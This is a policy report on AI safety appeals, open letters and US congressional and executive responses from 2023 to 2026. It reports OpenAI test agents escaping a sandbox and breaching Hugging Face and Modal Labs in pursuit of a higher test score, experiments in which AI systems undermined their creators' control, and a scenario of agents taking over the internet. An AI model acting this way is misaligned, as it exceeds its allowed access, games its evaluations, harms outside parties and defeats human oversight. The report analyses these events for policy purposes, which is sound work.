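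The signers turned to the companies because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked each company to make four promises. It would not forbid staff to criticize it over risks, or punish critics by withholding shares and other benefits they had already earned. It would let staff raise concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It would accept open criticism, provided that staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last promise was the most demanding, and the signers softened it by agreeing to use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed.

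These were modest requests, but they matter to legislators, who depend on insiders for much of what they know about unreleased models.

### Scientists from China and the West

The scientists who met in Venice three months later addressed a much longer list to governments. Their meeting, from September 5 to 8, 2024, was the third of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series that brings Chinese and Western researchers together. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI labs, hosted it with the Berggruen Institute. The organizers name more than 30 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also signed, as did a researcher at Anthropic, a Singaporean official and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Several signatories worked for the organizers.

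The full text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three requests. The first is for emergency agreements under which national AI safety authorities, convened by an international body, would register models, report incidents, set tripwires and plan for disasters together. The second is for a "safety assurance framework", which would require any developer whose model exceeded a set level of capability to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system was safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and for the most capable models states could require experts to approve it before any further training or deployment, in effect a license. The third is for global funds to support research on safety and on ways for a state to verify what developers, and perhaps other states,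 claim about their AI.

For the longer term, the scientists called for an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. In the meantime, they asked states to keep AI safety apart from their competition over AI capabilities.

No developer could have written a convincing quantitative safety case for a large model in 2024. The scientists acknowledged that testing gave only a coarse understanding of a model. Their request for verification research was therefore the most practical of the three, since a treaty needs a way to check compliance. It also had Chinese support. Ya-Qin Zhang, a convener of the dialogues and former president of the Chinese company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had used the results in their policies. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the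 organizers' account, quotes Zhang but gives no example.

### Red lines and a prohibition

At an earlier dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists had proposed "red lines" that no AI developer should cross. These red lines would have forbidden systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a wider group took up the idea in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signers urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

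The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organized the call. At launch, more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organizations had signed it. By late July 2026 the organizers counted more than 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organizations. They accept only signers "of significant standing or achievement", so these numbers do not measure public support. Some signers were legislators, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act.

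The organizers gave examples of red lines, such as bans on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, but they endorsed none of them and left the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign but harder to carry out, because governments would have to agree on both the lines and how to enforce them in about 15 months. With less than four weeks left, they have not done so.

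The Future of Life Institute launched a blunter appeal on October 22, 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement named no government or agency to impose the prohibition or judge when scientists had reached a consensus. Sanders nonetheless took up the request in his bill to ban superintelligence.

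The signers disagreed about what they were asking for. Russell described the request as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted by Hardin, 2026, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's release). That reading is reasonable if scientists can eventually make superintelligence safe, but otherwise the prohibition would be permanent.

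The signatories were more politically mixed than those of any earlier appeal. They included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The total number of signatories is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 who had signed a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's index of open letters listed 134,015.

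The institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside the statement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64% wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or never build it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that. It found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and someone who wants regulation may still want the United States to build superintelligence first. The 64% is the better number for a legislator to quote, though a campaigning organization commissioned the poll.

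*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) supports keeping people in charge of AI. The organizations that signed it in March 2026 included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Unions and churches, unlike groups of AI researchers, have members in every congressional district.

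### The economists' statement

By June, Amodei had returned to regulation with a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared political institutions to a tree that takes all day to say hello. Economists were also worried about speed in "We Must Act Now", published on July 13. They wrote that AI might become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years and drive an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it toward complementing people.

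The statement opened with more than 200 signatures and had nearly 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Signers included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and former officials such as Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary. Lichtenberg (2026) noted that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first signers.

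John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the request. He objected that policymakers were supposed to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and argued that nobody had steered the steam engine and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that developers were pursuing an agenda of displacing people from meaningful work, so steering AI had to come first. Korinek, one of the organizers, said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

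Cochrane has a point about the wording. The economists asked lawmakers to act without naming a specific measure, so either a research grant or a tax on automation could satisfy them. But his objection does not apply to the part of their request about understanding the economics first. Acemoglu's aim of redirecting AI is much more ambitious, and the list of names does not show how many of the other signers share it.

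### The July incident and "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden".

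The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came a week later. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The letter asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

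The AI workers' letter asked the US government for tools that Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described as a way to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". It did not ask for a pause in July 2026 or on any later date, so every training run could have continued even if the government had agreed to everything in the letter the next day. The 2023 pause letter, by contrast, asked for an immediate stop and left the means of checking it for later.

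The count rose from 1,134 on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), to more than 1,200 on July 29 (Nolan) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison). Besides Amodei, the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, several of Anthropic's founders, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company. thezvi quotes the company's view that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

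Many signers added personal comments, and some wanted much more than the letter asked for, so it is best read as the minimum they agreed on. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that safety work might not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks.

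A government can also grant this request without committing to use the results of verification research, so a lawmaker who thinks the danger is remote could still vote for it as insurance. But the signers did not specify what would show that a slowdown had become necessary, or who would decide. Without those answers, the tools could be ready and never used.

### September 2026

In late August Jon Benton resigned from Anthropic and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", but few people outside the industry noticed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and within a day his post on X had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

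Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports his view that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He added that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private.

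Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. This answers the suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising, at least in his case, but it does not make his forecasts more accurate. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reported his estimate of a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Hinton told the BBC that week that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. Legislators should treat such numbers as a measure of how worried the experts are.

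Coxon did not make a detailed request to lawmakers. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) reported that he hoped the July incident would make the companies more ready to slow down together. Four days after he resigned, his former chief executive proposed a way to do so.

#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. He wanted companies to continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order.

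- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside body such as METR continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and he asked governments to require it of the other companies.
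- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so it would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

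Anthropic's immediate promise covered only the evaluators. Any limit on speed would depend on coordination among companies, which Anthropic could not deliver alone and some governments might not permit, so Amodei did not commit his company to slow down if the others refused. Even without a slowdown, the evaluators would give outsiders a view of training that they have mostly lacked. They are also the only part of the plan that Congress could write into law without anyone else's agreement.

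#### Why he changed his mind

Amodei did not sign the pause letter, and he still thinks that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks, and they were not capable of much deception. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

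Two developments had persuaded him that the time was needed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He also admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

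The account of 2023 by Anthropic's chief executive is convincing about alignment research, which does need capable models to study, but weaker on the pause's other purposes. Lawmakers could have used the time to set up an agency, accredit auditors or negotiate with other countries, and none of that required more capable models. Three years later, governments would have to do much of that work before they could carry out his own plan. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then winning the race he proposed to slow.

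#### The rivals' replies

Altman and Musk answered the same day. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an earlier interview in which he proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis saw the essay as the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models.

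The agreement was notable but narrower than the headlines suggested. Only Altman adopted one of Amodei's steps. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction but proposed their own arrangements, and the three proposals would put different people in charge of testing. METR's staff would answer to METR, an industry body would presumably answer to its members, and under Musk's plan a company would learn about its rivals' unreleased products. None of the three said what rate of progress would be too fast.

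### Mathematicians, creators and a year's notice

Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, asked its president on September 16 to declare AI an emergency and to share that view with government and the media. Almost 200 researchers eventually signed. They argued from their own subject, mathematics, where an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. The signers judged that AI was working at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the field, and inferred that it was probably as strong in cybersecurity or the design of biological weapons. The inference is plausible for cybersecurity, where AI can check its own results much as it can in mathematics, but weaker for biology, which needs laboratory work.

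In early October more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, published a paper on the "intelligence explosion", an acceleration that would pack years of AI progress into months or less. They thought automated AI research was the most likely cause, since it might give one developer the equivalent of millions of top researchers. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, lists their three priorities for governments: requiring transparent reporting on automated AI research, with independent auditors inside the companies; finding ways to restrain an explosion; and preparing to adapt to one. The researchers called the consequences uncertain, but warned that the opportunity to act might close once an explosion began.

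*#TeamHuman*, a petition from the online creators behind Team Human, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Anyone can sign, and signers give a postal code so that the campaign can send each signature to the signer's representative. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. Meta's chief AI officer then warned that superintelligence was "arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path". Hinton appealed to Congress, which he thought had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

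### What changed after 2023

In 2023 the heads of the leading labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction but not a request to slow down. In 2026 Amodei signed the employees' letter and then asked for a slowdown himself, and his main rivals agreed. Economists, mathematicians, unions, churches and YouTube creators also joined the appeals. But some experts supported several appeals, so a lawmaker who adds up the supporters of each will count some people four or five times. Hinton and Bengio endorsed or signed the employees' letter of 2024, the Venice statement, the red lines call, the Statement on Superintelligence and the October paper. Acemoglu signed the pause letter, the red lines call, the Statement on Superintelligence and "We Must Act Now".

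The evidence behind the appeals improved over time. The signers of the pause letter had relied mostly on what future systems might do. By July 2025, when the scientists of the International Dialogues met in Shanghai, they could cite experiments in which AI systems had undermined their creators' attempts to control them. A year later, campaigners could also cite an actual break-in, a new proof of a famous theorem and AI that wrote most of its developers' code. This is good evidence that the models are capable and that developers cannot always contain them, but it does not establish how likely an AI is to cause a catastrophe, which is still a matter of judgment.

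The requests did not become more specific in the same way. The pause letter specified a length of time and a model that nobody should exceed, and the most detailed policy list of 2023 had seven parts. The later appeals with the most signatures were among the vaguest. The insiders of 2026 added a concrete way of checking on companies, by having outsiders work inside them, and asked for the means to slow down together. They were much less exact about how much slowing would be enough. Amodei gave a number only on November 30, when his outline for legislation included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days.

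## What the US Congress and the White House have done

Congress and the White House responded to the appeals many times between 2023 and 2026, but seldom with a law. Congress held hearings and forums, its members introduced many bills, and presidents issued orders and obtained voluntary commitments. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted rules on fake sexual images and on the military's own use of AI, but none on how a company trains or releases a frontier model.

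### Promises, forums and a short-lived order, 2023–2024

On July 21, 2023, four months after the pause letter, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would protect unreleased model weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and test models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered some of what witnesses had asked the Senate for that summer, but a company that broke one risked little beyond bad publicity.

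Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was binding. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, but the order gave officials no power to stop a model that worried them. Soon afterward the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the developers' consent. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to require these reports regularly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

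Congress spent 2023 and 2024 studying AI. In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators listened to executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The group's roadmap of May 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense and left committees to draft the rules. In the House, a bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published its report on December 17, 2024. Its recommendations, which the Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* describes as "broadly respected", favored gradual changes through existing agencies over one large law. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, concluded that such groups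 had "failed to advance bills beyond basic proposals and road maps".

On September 11, 2024, the House Science Committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills, according to Axios (2024). None of them regulated frontier models. One, the CREATE AI Act, would have given university researchers permanent access to computing power and data through a shared national resource, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

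Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced more than 150 bills on AI by the usual counts, though the exact number depends on whether it includes bills that mention AI only in passing. Congress enacted none that set rules for building or releasing AI models.

### Three decisions in 2025

Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a complaint. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, shows it as the only one enacted by August 3, 2026. Congress has found agreement easiest where the victims are identifiable and hardly anyone defends the conduct. According to the same list, the Senate passed a bill in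 January 2026 that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and in June the House passed a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. The risks from frontier models are harder to legislate on because experts still disagree about their size.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that House Republicans had put into a large tax and spending bill. The vote let states continue regulating AI but did not create federal rules. Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it. A second attempt at a freeze, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

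Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also notes that Congress passed the defense bill that month without the freeze but with some AI provisions, including one requiring intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their own models are.

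### What the White House did in 2026

In March the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. According to the Associated Press, the White House called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. That list does not include outside testing of powerful models.

Three months later, officials were testing models themselves. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack ability. Bullock credits the announcement with changing the view of the administration, which had dismissed the national security risks for months. Under an order Trump signed on June 2, developers could submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Defense and security agencies were to develop classified tests for these reviews. In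 *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) judged that the order, though voluntary, went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

It remained voluntary in practice for ten days. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify pulling access for everyone. On June 12 the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it cut off public access worldwide. On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted all the controls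 but reserved the right to "reevaluate". At the end of the month the White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers that officials had vetted.

The episode produced something close to a licensing system, with no published standards or appeal procedure. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain the legal basis for the controls. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who was writing a federal bill with Obernolte, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models. The controls showed that the United States had some power over frontier models before Congress acted, but companies could not know in advance how officials would use it.

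In July the administration set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share software flaws found by AI, and reportedly considered an industry-backed regulator. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also reported that CAISI's director left after three months. The government introduced its voluntary security review in early August, but The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that the terms were still unclear in mid-September.

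The accord that six companies signed on September 29 added promises about internal controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that one passage, on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, came after three of the signatories disclosed such incidents. The text also says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which the Associated Press read as opening the door to regulation. But Senator Adam Schiff said on October 8 that there was "just too much profit motive" for voluntary rules to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

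On December 3 the White House task force that oversees the accord met the companies and announced its first deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" hold a board committee review by the same day. The deadlines make broken commitments easier to spot, but the accord still has no penalty for them. An auditor hired at the end of December is also unlikely to have examined much before a January board review.

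### How one draft became eleven bills

The most ambitious bill in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, two days after Trump's order. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a limit on state laws before Trahan agreed. The draft combined a three-year limit on those laws with audits and reporting duties for the largest developers. Four colleagues, two from each party, joined the release.

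Few groups outside the software industry welcomed the draft. Unions and consumer groups criticized its limit on state laws. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

As a single bill, the draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Saxena reported that the sponsors therefore divided it into 11 bills by subject. Most went to the Science Committee, and the safety rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told Saxena that the bills had cleared the Science Committee in July, but the committee voted on June 25, and its record, House Science Committee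 Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, lists ten bills. Some were older than the draft and had been reintroduced, including the CREATE AI Act and an AI education bill that the committee had approved in 2024.

The House Science Committee approved most of the ten bills unanimously and the CREATE AI Act by 29–0. Judging by the list in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), members agreed easily because the bills would fund research, training and voluntary guidelines without requiring developers to do anything.

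The bill that matters most for oversight would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Bullock notes that the draft authorized $100 million a year for the center. The bill authorizes $20 million, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored an increase but wanted to settle the figure later. Without more money, CAISI could struggle to do the work that every serious frontier bill would assign it.

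In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a recombined package. Instead, Trahan rewrote the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on by December 4.

### September in Congress

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 prompted more activity in Congress in a week than there had been in most of the year. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Josh Hawley announced that his Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had published a licensing plan together in 2023, asked leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program to evaluate advanced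 AI. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said they hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks, but had published no text by mid-September.

The best example of bipartisan cooperation was a letter that Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released on September 16. Ten House members signed it, including the Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. They urged congressional leaders to "urgently advance legislation" and called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, Common Dreams reported. The same day, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. In a letter to Senate leaders that day, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent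 audits and no weakening of state laws.

Johnson had already rejected the idea of an emergency session, telling CNN on September 13 that it would let China win the race and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules. The next day, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. The House had four working days left before a recess that lasted until after the election, and it held no vote on frontier AI in that time. The Senate also left without passing an AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

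### The election and the quarrel over a committee

AI had some part in the Democrats' victory on November 3. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no view on superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The election is therefore better evidence of voter support for laws on data centers than for laws on frontier models.

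The new majority has not decided who should write its AI bills. Lieu and Bill Foster had pressed the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to create a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject. In October Jeffries declined to rule it out. By November, Lau and colleagues reported, some of the Democrats due to lead House committees were working to stop such a panel, which would take subjects away from their committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen favored a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader over Van Hollen on December 1, has not taken a position.

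This dispute could decide how fast a bill moves. A single committee could spare sponsors from having their bill divided, as the Great American AI Act was. But a new committee would need time to hire staff, and the existing committees know the agencies they oversee. A cross-party group of more than two dozen House members has founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus can draft bills and explain incidents to colleagues, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

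### Where the main bills stand

The table below shows the status of the main bills. The SAFE AI Act listed there is the House discussion draft, not Senator Mark Warner's July proposal of the same name.

| Bill | Main sponsors | First public | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), at first with Obernolte (R) | July 23, 2026 | In a House committee; Trahan has published a revision without Obernolte |
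| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | December 2026 | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | November 2026, as an outline | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | Introduced in the House; Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Introduced in the Senate; sponsors requested a vote in September 2026 |
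| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | July 21, 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | September 3, 2026 | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | Obernolte (R) | June 2026 | Cleared committee on June 25; no House vote by September 17 |

Congress may still restrict sales of AI chips to China before January. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding such limits to the year-end defense bill. The push gained strength from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

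### Did the appeals move Congress?

Supporters of open letters often point to the bills that followed them. The dates allow a partial test.

| Period | Appeals, incidents and votes | Federal steps |
|---|---|---|
| March–October 2023 | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk | Senate hearings; company promises; Biden's order |
| September–December 2025 | Red lines call; Statement on Superintelligence | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; Trump's order against state laws |
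| April–June 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Voluntary review; Great American AI Act; export controls |
| July–August 2026 | Economists' statement; Hugging Face hack; AI workers' letter | FRONTIER, Kill Switch and Warner bills |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns; Amodei's essay | Bill on rogue agents; Beyer letter; White House accord |
| November–December 2026 | Midterm elections | New caucus; revised FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI and MONITOR bills |

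Sanders and Greg Casar announced their superintelligence bill five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have prompted it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, which predated both the hack and the AI workers' letter, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was almost a year old when its sponsors demanded a vote. Solender (2026) similarly wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings in September revived existing bills.

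It is much harder to establish that an appeal caused a bill. Between April and November 2026 lawmakers faced Mythos, the hack, several resignations and an election campaign, and any of these could explain a bill published in December. The reasons lawmakers gave provide some evidence, and they mostly concern events. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the June draft. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face hack when they announced a bill on rogue agents on September 9 (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In August the hack also led Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to seek new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Politicians may prefer to cite an attack that voters have heard of, so these statements could understate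 the influence of letters and private briefings. Beyer, for one, mentioned both the attacks and the warnings from researchers.

Public opinion explains the timing less well. In December 2025, 67% of respondents to a Searchlight Institute survey worried that the government was doing too little about AI's harms. An Annenberg survey early in 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. In September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the results do not show a trend, but a large majority was already dissatisfied months before the burst of bills. How much voters cared may have changed over the summer, but these polls did not measure that.

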